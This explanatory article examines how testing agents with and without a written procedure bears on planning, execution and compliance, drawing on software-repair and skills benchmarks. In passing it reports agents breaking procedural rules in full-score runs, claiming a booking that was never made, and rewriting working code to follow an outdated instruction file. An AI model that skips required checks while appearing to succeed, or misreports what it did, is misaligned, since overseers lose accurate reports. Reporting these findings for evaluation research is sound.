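# Testing Language-Model Agents With and Without a Given Procedure: What the Comparison Shows About Compliance, Planning and Reliability

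## What is compared, and why the difference is hard to read

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps. It calls a tool (such as a search, a database query or a payment), reads the result, and uses it to choose the next call. Much of the work that firms want to hand to agents already has a written procedure, like those that hospitals and warehouses keep for their staff. An evaluator can therefore test an agent twice on the same tasks, once with the procedure in its instructions and once with the task alone, and compare the success rates. These two rates alone cannot establish how well the agent plans for itself or how well it follows steps.

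### A refund procedure

Take a shop that uses an agent to answer refund requests. Its procedure runs as follows:

1. Verify the customer's identity.
2. Look up the order.
3. If the refund comes to $100 or less, issue it. If it comes to more, pass the request to a supervisor, unless the goods arrived damaged; in that case issue the refund whatever the amount.
4. Send a confirmation.

The shop is invented, but *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, includes a similar sample test. Its grader checks for identity verification, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation.

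A standard operating procedure, or SOP, is a written set of steps, conditions and exceptions for a recurring task. Real SOPs are less tidy than this definition suggests. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,411 test tasks built on twelve business procedures, reproduces part of a health centre's SOP for registering patients. Steps 4 and 6 both require checking the patient's insurance. There is no explanation on the page of how to do this or why to do it twice, though a clerk who has worked there for a year probably knows.

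The model reaches the shop's tools through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory of earlier steps. Anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic points out. Each run leaves a trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and observations, and an outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. The two can conflict, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation.

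### Planning, execution and compliance

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Compliance is how closely the agent's recorded actions match the procedure it received. At the refund desk, any one of these can fail while the other two succeed.

Suppose a customer mentions that the email address on the account no longer works, and the procedure has no step for that. The agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, refunds $80, sends the confirmation to the old address, and only then updates the address. It complied with the procedure and executed every written step correctly. But it took the one step it had to work out for itself too late, which is a planning failure. For database work, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) likewise counts a sequence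 as a planning error when each operation is valid in isolation but the order does irreversible damage.

Now suppose the customer is returning two items, at $38 and $45, and the agent adds them up to $93. It takes the right steps and the right branch but pays the wrong amount, so only execution has failed. *PACT* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screens, isolates 23 real cases of this kind, in which a model stated a valid next step and then produced an action that did not fit it. When the researchers held the valid plan fixed and had the same model generate the action again, it chose correctly in 13 of the 23. After training aimed at the actions, it chose correctly in all 23.

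If the agent skips the identity check but refunds the right $83 to the right person and confirms the refund, the outcome is correct and only compliance has failed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) suggests that this is common. In 48 of 58 runs that earned full marks on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, broke at least one procedural rule. The benchmark grades the final state of the database and the agent's final message, so these breaches did not lower the scores.

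How much of a procedure an agent may skip and still count as compliant is a matter of convention. *One Step at a Time* (2026) counts a run as compliant if the agent uses at least half of the expected tools. It separately reports ungrounded answers, which are correct answers from runs below that threshold. The refund procedure needs four tools, so an agent that skips only the identity check still passes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) distinguishes making the right tool calls with the right parameters from respecting constraints such as authorization and escalation. By that standard, skipping the identity check is a serious fault.

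Researchers also divide planning in different ways. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, separate writing a complete plan before acting from choosing the next action or two based on the results so far. A model can be much better at one than the other. GPT-4o, released in 2024, wrote a correct complete plan in 19.5% of cases and chose correct next steps in 57.6%, while GPT-5, released a year later, scored 74.5% and 77.4%. The two tests used different cases, but a gap remained when the researchers compared both on the same 300. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, focus more on the kind of plan. An agent may fix its steps in advance, revise them as it goes, split the job into subgoals, or try several candidate plans and keep the best result. Choosing the wrong kind of plan is a different failure from abandoning the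 right kind halfway.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified two abilities by fitting statistical models to language models' answers on 1,040 planning problems. The first is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is judging whether a goal can be reached at all, and what any route to it must pass through. The first ability improved with larger models and longer written reasoning, but the second barely changed.

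A written procedure relieves an agent of some parts of this work more than others, and every guided run still involves some planning. The shop's agent no longer has to compose a whole plan, but it must still look at what the order database returned and decide which branch of step 3 applies.

### The usual reading and its arithmetic

A guided run is one in which the evaluator gives the agent the procedure or plan; in an unguided run the agent gets only the task. Each version of the set-up is a condition. The guidance gain is the success rate of the guided runs minus that of the unguided runs on the same tasks, in percentage points. (A success rate is an average over runs, and so differs from pass^k, the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed.)

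Behind the usual reading of the gain stands a simple model with two factors. To succeed unguided, an agent must first arrive at an adequate plan and then carry it out:

$$P(\text{unguided success}) = P(\text{adequate plan}) \times P(\text{correct execution} \mid \text{adequate plan})$$

In a guided run the evaluator has supplied the plan, so the first factor drops out:

$$P(\text{guided success}) = P(\text{correct execution})$$

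If an agent executes its own adequate plans exactly as well as the ones it receives, dividing its unguided success rate by its guided success rate cancels the execution terms and leaves the probability of an adequate plan. An agent that succeeds in 40% of unguided runs and 70% of guided ones would then plan adequately in 40/70, or about 57%, of tasks.

The ratio does this, but evaluators more often quote the difference. Under the same model, the guidance gain equals P(correct execution) × (1 − P(adequate plan)), so it depends on execution as well as planning. An agent that also plans adequately in four tasks out of seven, but executes only half as well, goes from 20% to 35%. It gains 15 points, where the other agent gained 30. A small gain can therefore mean either that an agent hardly needs the plan or that it executes any plan poorly.

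Multiplying separate chances of success has some precedent. Huang and colleagues compared models that do this with models in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A multiplying model with two abilities fit best after a penalty for complexity. Both abilities are part of planning, though, so the result supports the form of the equation above only by analogy.

### Two agents that rise from 40% to 70%

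The more serious problem is that a procedure contains facts as well as steps. Suppose the shop tests two agents on 70 refund requests, none involving damaged goods. When the agents know what to do, both carry it out correctly 70% of the time.

The disorderly agent happens to assume the right limit of $100, but it fails on 30 of the 70 requests because it issues the refund before looking up the order or leaves out a step. Its plan is adequate in the other 40, and it carries it out correctly in 28 of them.

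The uninformed agent puts the steps in the right order every time. It can't know that the shop requires a supervisor's approval above $100, and assumes the limit is $250. In 40 of the requests, the sum is below $100 or above $250, so the wrong assumption does no harm, and the agent completes 28 of them. In the other 30, the sum is between $100 and $250, and the agent fails every time because it pays without the required approval.

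| On 70 refund requests | Disorderly agent | Uninformed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps adequate and in the right order | 40 | 70 |
| Failures caused by the unknown limit | 0 | 30 |
| Successes without the procedure | 28 (40%) | 28 (40%) |
| Successes with the procedure | 49 (70%) | 49 (70%) |
| Planning ability, as the ratio estimates it | 4/7 | 4/7 |

The estimate is right for the disorderly agent but wrong for the uninformed agent, which never misplaced a step. For the uninformed agent, the 4/7 measures how often the sum in the test requests fell outside the range from $100 to $250. If the evaluator had written only small requests, this agent would have scored 70% in both conditions. If every request had been between $100 and $250, it would have scored zero without the procedure and 70% with it.

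The uninformed agent's wrong choice of branch counts as bad planning only if "planning ability" includes knowing the house rules of a shop one has never dealt with, which skill at planning can't supply. Sinha and colleagues avoid this confusion by treating knowledge as a third item beside planning and execution. Their experiments soundly isolate execution by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge, so that any remaining failure is a failure of execution. But taking the document away removes both the plan and the knowledge, so a failure without it can't be attributed to planning alone.

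For the uninformed agent, the shop could replace the document with one line in the agent's instructions giving the $100 figure, but that line would not help the disorderly agent.

### Where the comparison came from

The comparison took its present form in *FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which tested OpenAI models on 51 scenarios, including apartment management and parcel delivery. *FlowBench* presented the workflow for each scenario as plain text, as code and as a flowchart, and added a condition called "None" in which the agent had descriptions of its tools but no workflow. A second model played the customer, and a session counted as a success if it met all of the customer's goals. When the agent was told which scenario it was in, GPT-4o succeeded in 35.1% of sessions without the workflow and 41.7% with the text version.

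Xiao and colleagues divide a workflow's content into the steps and their order, the rules for particular conditions, and facts about tools and data. Their "None" condition removes both the steps and the rules, so the gain of 6.6 points could come from agents no longer misplacing a step, learning a threshold, or both. Facts about tools mattered too, since GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 31.9% to 28.9% when the researchers also removed the tool descriptions.

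*FlowBench* does not apply the two-factor model, but its figures show how the model behaves on real data. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate was 29.8% without the workflow, 37.0% with the text version and 31.3% with the code version. The ratio of unguided to guided success therefore puts its planning ability at 81% using the text version and 95% using the code version, even though both versions contain the same workflow and both ratios use the same unguided runs. Sampling noise may account for part of the difference, since the benchmark has only 536 sessions in total. The more likely explanation is the one Xiao and colleagues give for the code version's weak results, which is that weaker models have trouble reading code. When an agent has trouble reading the document, its guided score falls, and the ratio then overstates its planning ability.

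*SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turned a written procedure for household chores in a text-based game into a decision graph, with an IF condition on each branch. Success rose from 84.3% to 88.8%, or six more tasks out of 134. However, the harness also limited the agent at each step to the actions the procedure allowed, so the guided agent had fewer actions to choose from as well as a procedure to follow. Even then, it sometimes ignored the procedure. For example, it tended to pick up the desk lamp when told to pick up another object and examine it under the lamp.

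### Who uses it now

Firms that automate their procedures are the largest group of users. According to Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs*, Amazon's teams use thousands of standard operating procedures (SOPs) to guide agents in work such as code review and incident response, and began writing them because agents that had performed flawlessly in development behaved unpredictably on real cases. Amazon's cloud division also ships such SOPs to its customers (AWS, 2026). The with-and-without test has become routine in this setting. The core advice in Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills*, part of the documentation for a common format for packaging agent instructions, is to run every test case with and without the instructions and weigh the gain in pass rate against the extra time and computation.

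These firms hold the agent fixed and test what the document adds. They can interpret the guidance gain without a theory of planning, since the refund procedure adds 30 points on those 70 requests with either agent. A gain of zero is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* distinguishes instructions that help a model do what it could not do reliably before from instructions that record how a particular team wants the work done. If the model starts to pass the tests without the first kind, those instructions may have become unnecessary. The shop's identity check is of the second kind. The shop wants it even if every refund comes out right without it, and a test that grades only outcomes will show no gain from it.

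Benchmark builders more often hold the document fixed and vary the agent, as Nandi and colleagues do. *SupChain-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on supply-chain work governed by SOPs, also includes an agent that receives no SOP and writes its own procedure before using its tools. This agent achieved the strongest and most consistent tool use in the study. Labeling its runs "unguided" would be misleading, because the agent had a procedure even though it wasn't given one.

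Evaluators of autonomy care most about the unguided score, because they want to know what an agent can do without being given the steps. Oota and colleagues test three conditions: an agent with no explicit plan, an agent with its own plan in its instructions, and an agent whose harness forces it to follow the plan it declared. No human supplies the steps in any of them, so the plan cannot give the agent a shop's private rules. In the simpler comparison, the supplied procedure can include such rules as well as the steps, so an evaluator who took the uninformed agent's 40% as a sign that it cannot organise its own work would underestimate it on every job where it could look up the relevant figures.

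## Software repair with the plan given, removed and altered

The usual plan for fixing a bug is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code and check the change. This plan is a cleaner test case than the refund procedure because it is sensible in any project and contains no private rule like the $100 limit, so deleting it removes little besides the steps. In *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, a study of 16,991 runs, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) deleted, shortened, extended, reordered and repeated the plan. Even without it, their agents still followed much of it, presumably because they had learned it in training.

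Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the project and edits the code. The issue counts as resolved if the edited project passes the tests for that issue and the tests that check that existing features still work. The agents ran in SWE-agent, a harness with tools for reading, editing and running code, and used one of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, or Devstral-small, a smaller model specialised in coding.

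### The plan and its eight versions

SWE-agent's standard instructions set out four phases:

1. Navigate: search the project and read the files that bear on the issue.
2. Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validate: run that test again, and write further ones, to check the patch.

Other programming agents, such as OpenHands and Trae Agent, have similar plans in their prompts. The plan is only advice, since nothing in the harness prevents an agent from submitting a patch it has never run.

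| Setting | Phases in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
| No plan | None |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Existing tests added | Run existing tests, navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, run existing tests |
| Summary added | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, summarise the changes |
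| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminders | The standard plan, repeated every five steps |

### Scoring a run against the plan

Liu and colleagues reduce each trajectory to the sequence of phases it passed through. They then compute three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Let $\Phi$ be the set of $m$ phases in the plan, and $A$ the set of phases that occur in the run, including any that the plan does not contain. Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that occur at all:

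$$PPC = \frac{|\Phi \cap A|}{|\Phi|}$$

Order compliance uses the step numbers $i_1, \ldots, i_m$ at which the agent first enters each phase, listed in the plan's order. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of these numbers, which is the largest number of phases that began in the right relative order:

$$POC = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1, \ldots, i_m)}{m}$$

Phase fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of activity from outside the plan:

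$$PPF = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup A|}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

Returning to an earlier phase does not lower an agent's score. In one successful run, DeepSeek-R1 navigated, reproduced the bug, patched it, validated the patch, patched again to handle some corner cases and reran its test, scoring 1 throughout.

In another failed run, the agent went through all four phases but in the wrong order. It spent steps 1 to 4 on a script to reproduce the bug, then read through the code in steps 5 to 7. It first tried to patch at step 8 and first validated at step 10. Listed in the plan's order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence (for example, 1, 8, 10) has three terms, so order compliance is 3/4. Phase compliance and fidelity are both 1, and the overall score is $(1 \times 3/4 \times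 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$.

In a third run, which also failed, the agent navigated in steps 1 to 3, patched at step 4 and submitted. Two of the four phases occurred, so phase compliance is 1/2. They occurred in the right order, but the divisor is still 4, so order compliance is 1/2 as well. With fidelity at 1, the overall score is $(1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

A skipped phase thus lowers two of the three scores, and a misplaced phase lowers only one. As a result, the overall score can stay high when an agent ignores a change to the plan. Suppose the plan puts patching before reproduction, but the agent works in the usual order. Three of the four phases still begin in the right relative order, so the agent scores 0.91 despite disregarding the only thing the evaluator changed. An agent that still reproduces bugs when the plan omits that phase has a fidelity of 3/4 and also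 scores 0.91 overall. For an altered plan, the component score that the alteration should affect is a better measure.

The scores also show only that a phase occurred, so an agent that validates its patch with a test that could never fail gets the same credit as one that checks it properly.

### Compliance with the standard plan

Devstral-small followed the prescribed phases and their order most closely, but also did a lot outside the plan. GPT-5 mini often went straight from reading to patching on easier issues and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but often skipped phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the plan.

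Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran the project's existing tests, a step the standard plan does not include. This lowers their fidelity, but Liu and colleagues regard it as good practice and conclude that the plan is incomplete.

They also conclude that following the plan helps all four agents, but the correlations support this for only two. Compliance was higher in resolved runs than in unresolved ones for Devstral-small (*p* = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (*p* = 0.032). For DeepSeek-V3, the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.60). GPT-5 mini complied more in unresolved runs, though this too could be chance (*p* = 0.285). Issue difficulty also confounds the comparison. GPT-5 mini followed the plan most closely on hard issues, which it was more likely to fail regardless, while another agent might complete all four phases in order because the issue was easy. Changing the plan while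 keeping the issues the same gives better evidence.

### Running the agents without a plan

In the no-plan setting, the agent received only the issue and an instruction to change the code to meet the issue's requirements. Devstral-small still began by navigating, and most of its runs went through the four phases in the standard order, with some other activity in between. GPT-5 mini also followed part of the standard plan but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly stopped after navigating and patching.

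Every model succeeded less often without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but much larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, which had complied least when given the plan. Most of the issues that agents solved only with the plan were of medium difficulty.

This fits poorly with the two-factor model, in which an unguided agent must first come up with its own plan. Devstral-small went through the same phases on most of 500 issues without being told to. It probably fell back on a sequence it had learned from examples of software repair, as Liu and colleagues suppose, rather than planning each repair separately. If so, the experiment compares a written plan with a learned one, and the guidance gain measures how much better the written one works. Devstral-small's small loss is evidence that its habits resemble the standard plan, but not that it could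 organise a job for which it had no such habits.

Low unguided scores are also hard to interpret, because they could come from a model that is unable to plan or from one that never tried. The DeepSeek models have a poor habit of patching and stopping, but they may still be able to work out a better sequence if something prompts them to think about it.

DeepSeek-R1's results also cast doubt on the two-factor model's treatment of the guided score as a measure of execution alone. DeepSeek-R1 often did not carry out the plan, yet did far worse without it, so the text of the plan apparently affected its runs in some way other than by fixing the sequence of phases. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan keeps an agent's step-by-step reasoning directed at the goal even when the agent doesn't follow it properly, and that without it the DeepSeek models settled on an answer too early. The models' no-plan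 runs were indeed shorter and simpler. Whatever the mechanism, dividing DeepSeek-R1's unguided success rate by its guided one would not measure its ability to plan.

### Issues solved only without the plan

Each agent also solved some issues without the plan that it had failed to solve with it. Most of these successes were probably luck. Agents' results vary from one run to the next, so Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and identified the issues on which an agent's result never changed.

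| Model | Issues with the same result in every standard-plan run (of 500) | Issues solved only without the plan | Of these, still so after the repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 401 | 34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 323 | 23 | 4 |
| Devstral-small | 308 | 28 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 287 | 11 | 7 |

Of the 96 cases, 31 remained, and some of these could still be due to chance. If the no-plan setting ran only once, an agent that solves an issue one time in four, with or without the plan, has about a one-in-ten chance of failing three times with the plan and then succeeding without it.

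Depending on the model, between a fifth and more than two-fifths of the issues were unstable, meaning that their result changed between runs of the same plan. Liu and colleagues also applied McNemar's test, which uses only the issues whose result changed between two runs to check whether the changes went mostly in one direction. They found significant differences between runs of the same plan, so a significant difference between single runs of two different plans may not come from the plans. They therefore repeated their comparisons on the stable issues alone, and report that the main patterns held.

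The researchers read the surviving cases and found the same pattern in all four models. With the standard plan, the agent wrote a faulty test when trying to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped reproduction and wrote the correct patch.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen these issues and their solutions in training (data contamination), and that the plan drew them away from an answer they already had. This is possible, since the issues and fixes had been public on GitHub for years. But a model can also skip reproducing an issue because its description makes the fix obvious, which is how Liu and colleagues explain GPT-5 mini's shortcuts on easy issues. A correct patch written without a test looks the same in both cases. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the models for the patch without giving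 them the project, or by rewriting the issues so that a memorised answer no longer fits.

### The 31 issues from SWE-bench Pro

To check for contamination, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built from projects whose licences make them less likely to appear in training data. They kept the 31 of its 266 Python issues that at least one of the four models had solved with the standard plan. On these, compliance was 13% lower on average across the models and settings. The DeepSeek models in particular mostly alternated between navigating and patching, and did not reach validation.

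This fits the idea that agents follow the plan better on familiar material, but SWE-bench Pro is both less familiar and harder, and harder issues would have the same effect. The sample is also very small, so each issue accounts for more than three percentage points. It includes only issues that a model had solved with the standard plan, so some of the other settings would show lower success rates even if the plan made no difference.

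The number of issues that qualified is also puzzlingly low. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports that DeepSeek-V3 in unmodified SWE-agent solved 21.8% of the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro. That would be nearly 60 issues for one model, against 31 for all four models together in the earlier study. On SWE-bench Verified, both studies report the same figure, 191 of 500. Some difference in the set-up presumably explains the gap, but the 31-issue result deserves little weight until someone identifies that difference.

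### Removing a phase

Removing one phase from the plan did more harm than the no-plan results might suggest. When the plan left out only reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still reproduced bugs in many runs, but less consistently than with no plan, and their success fell notably. The incomplete plan seems to have partly suppressed a habit the models kept when given no plan, as if the omission were deliberate.

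Removing validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it relied on that phase to catch and improve wrong patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, lost only a little. Devstral-small lost less than it had when reproduction was removed. Liu and colleagues take this as another sign of contamination, reasoning that the model could write correct patches without validating them. Their fidelity scores weaken this argument. Devstral-small averaged about 0.65 under the plan without validation. Since that plan had three phases, a typical run included between one and two kinds of activity outside it, and validation may well have been one of them. In the few issues that agents reliably solved only under this plan, the researchers found that the agents had continued to validate their patches.

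DeepSeek-R1's collapse came from badly formatted tool calls. In 349 runs without the reproduction phase, the model wrote its calls as ordinary text instead of in the format the harness could read. The harness returned errors, the model repeated the mistake, and the run ended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had already reported in *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) that an earlier release occasionally struggled to call functions correctly. It is unclear why removing one phase from a plan should make this so much worse. Liu and colleagues say that the removal destabilised the model's interaction with the harness, but this mostly restates the effect.

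A run that ends because of malformed calls gives almost no evidence about planning, since the model may have known which file to open next and been unable to open it. These errors also ended most of DeepSeek-R1's runs without validation, and they could account for part of its loss in the no-plan setting. Reporting the number of malformed calls beside the success rate in every setting would show how much of each loss had to do with the plan.

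Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini's results support this, as do Devstral-small's when the plan omitted reproduction. DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence because of the malformed calls, and DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse when the plan omitted validation. The finding seems to hold when an agent depends on the missing phase and follows the plan closely enough to skip it.

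### Adding, reordering and repeating phases

Adding steps to the plan did not improve the agents' results. Liu and colleagues told the agents to run the project's existing tests at the start and again at the end, which is ordinary good practice. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small were already doing much of this, and their success barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 did worse. It received pages of test output before it had looked for the bug, then focused on setting up the test environment and on results unrelated to the issue. DeepSeek-R1 again failed mainly through malformed tool calls, so it is unclear whether it would have followed the longer plan. Asking for a summary of the changes before submission had little effect on most agents' behavior.

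The reordered plan put patching before reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 often patched straight after navigating, as the new plan required, and solved 196 issues instead of 191. Its success rate on the issues with stable results went from 38.3% to 38%, so the five extra issues were probably noise. Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs before patching them despite the new plan, and its success rate fell moderately, as did GPT-5 mini's.

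The runs establish only that Devstral-small kept to its usual order when given a new one, and it still did worse than before. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents preferring an effective workflow to a prescribed order. But because Devstral-small did not follow the new order, we can't know whether following it would have been even worse. DeepSeek-V3 did follow the new order and did no worse than before.

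Reminders, which repeated the standard plan every five steps, were the only change that raised every model's success, and the benefit remained on the stable issues. The proposed explanation is that the instructions lose influence as the run grows longer and fills with file contents and error messages, so the agent strays, for example into unrelated directories. However, only DeepSeek-V3's compliance score improved; the other three models' scores stayed about the same. If the reminders worked by keeping those three models on the plan, they did so within the phases, for instance by making navigation more purposeful, an effect the score would not measure.

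The follow-up replaces the fixed schedule with a monitor that intervenes when an agent departs from the plan, repeats itself or stays too long in one phase. A stronger model then suggests the next step. This raised DeepSeek-V3's score on SWE-bench Verified from 38.2% to 49.4%. Part of the gain comes from the stronger model's advice about the particular bug rather than from better compliance. When the monitor could send only standard messages, DeepSeek-V3's gain on SWE-bench Pro shrank from 12.3 points to 3.2.

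Since these results are mixed, it makes sense that Liu and colleagues do not aim for a perfect compliance score. They accept that actions outside the plan can be productive, and they want to train models to follow whatever plan they receive while adapting to what they find. This is reasonable for software repair, where tests can check the patch and the steps that produced it matter less. It would not suit the refund desk, where the shop wants the identity check for its own sake. Even in software repair, adapting should mean more than reverting to habit, and we cannot determine from a compliance score which of the two an agent did.

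### Stronger models

All four models are far behind the best models of late 2026. Nobody has repeated all eight settings on newer models, though several experiments cover some of them.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the removal of a phase. The researchers examined six stronger models on the same 500 issues, in a simpler harness that lets the model decide whether to write tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the issues and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage test-writing. The agents started or stopped writing tests as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of issues, depending on the model. The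 number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Reproduction and validation appear to matter much less to strong models than they did to GPT-5 mini, but Chen and colleagues counted only Python files whose names follow the usual conventions for tests. Their count would leave out an agent that checks its patch with a one-line command or with a script called something like "reproduce.py". GPT-5.2 may have been validating its patches in such ways. Asking for more or fewer test files is also a milder change than removing a phase from the plan.

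*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) directly compares GPT-5.4 with and without a workflow on 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The workflow was to research, plan, implement and verify. At low reasoning effort, the model solved 35 tasks either way, and the workflow raised the cost by 56%. At medium effort, the agent with the workflow solved eight tasks that the other did not, and missed four that the other solved. At high effort, those numbers were five and two. If the workflow made no difference, chance alone would produce splits at least this uneven 39% and 45% of the time, so the workflow may have had no effect on accuracy. That would be expected if GPT-5.4 already worked in roughly this way, or if it planned well from scratch, and the success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

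The follow-up by Liu and colleagues includes one fairly strong model, MiniMax-M2.5, which solved 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified in unmodified SWE-agent. The monitor detected plan violations, such as patching before locating the bug or submitting without validation, in 6.2% of MiniMax-M2.5's runs on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 28.2% and 80.7% for DeepSeek-V3, so the standard reminders had little to correct. In the SWE-bench Pro runs where MiniMax-M2.5 received them, it solved 15 issues it had previously failed and failed 15 it had previously solved. Its overall success rate still rose by 1.7 points, but the rise must have come from runs in which the monitor sent no reminder. Reminders may therefore mainly help models that often violate the plan.

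A bad plan can still make a capable model perform worse. The same experiment tested SAGE, a method in which a stronger model reads an agent's first attempt and writes a new plan for a second. With these plans, the success rate fell from 52.5% to 50.4% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 21.8% to 18.8% for DeepSeek-V3, but rose from 13.2% to 18.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The drop for MiniMax-M2.5 is small enough to be noise. Individual runs show the harm more clearly. In one, the plan directed Gemini 2.5 Flash to a file that did not exist, and the agent searched for it for ten steps before giving up on an issue it had solved without help.

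Learned habits also persist in newer models. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 frontier models on the rules that coding agents receive in prompts, project files and tool descriptions. All 12 followed rules that contradicted their default behavior less accurately than rules in general. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that coding agents in real projects follow the instructions in project files more often than not, but some instructions have almost no effect.

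Agents can be too obedient when an instruction does not conflict with their habits. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Claude Code's choices agreed with the existing code only 7.5% of the time, and Codex CLI's only 0.8%. Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised agreement to 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex CLI, and the rewriting stopped.

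## Professional tasks with and without written skill documents

The usual plan for fixing a bug contains little that a programmer doesn't already know. A written procedure for analysing floods or comparing financial filings also names data sources, thresholds and file formats, so removing it takes away much more than the steps. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such documents help on 87 professional tasks, with 18 model-harness pairings. The documents raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. At least part of this gain came from facts that the task descriptions had left out.

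### What a Skill contains and how an agent finds it

A Skill is a folder of files about one class of tasks. Its only required file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates, worked examples and reference documents.

In SkillsBench, the agent works in an isolated environment that contains the task's data, and test scripts mark its output as pass or fail. The contributors estimated that a specialist would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and more than four hours for another 28. Each pairing attempted every task three times without Skills and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 runs.

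At the start of a guided run, the harness shows the agent only the names and descriptions of the available Skills. The task description never mentions the Skills, and the agent chooses which to open, so it may not open any. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex opened at least one of the task's Skills in 99.2% of guided runs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands did so in 46.4%.

The gain depends heavily on whether the model opens a Skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened one in 54.0% of its guided runs and succeeded in 68.7% of those. In the remaining runs it succeeded about 34% of the time, almost exactly its rate without Skills (33.8%). If an unopened Skill has no effect, the whole gain of 19.0 points came from the runs in which the model opened one, where the gain averaged about 35 points. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 in Codex gained only about 20 points when it opened a Skill, although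 its overall gain was slightly larger, at 19.7 points.

### The gain by model and domain

All 18 pairings of model and harness did better with Skills. The smallest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the largest was 25.7, for GLM 5.1, both in OpenHands. The gain also depended on the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points in Google's Gemini CLI, 5.8 more than in OpenHands.

| Domain | Gain (points) | Without Skills | With Skills | Tasks |
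|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

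Li and colleagues suggest that Skills help most where models saw few relevant procedures in training. The small gain in software engineering fits this, since the agents in the software-repair experiments followed much of the standard plan even when they weren't given it. But each domain has so few tasks that two or three unusual ones can change its average a lot.

### Normalized gain

An agent that already completes 90% of its tasks can gain at most 10 points. Li and colleagues therefore also report normalized gain, a measure from research on physics teaching, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

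$$g = \frac{P(\text{success with Skills}) - P(\text{success without Skills})}{1 - P(\text{success without Skills})}$$

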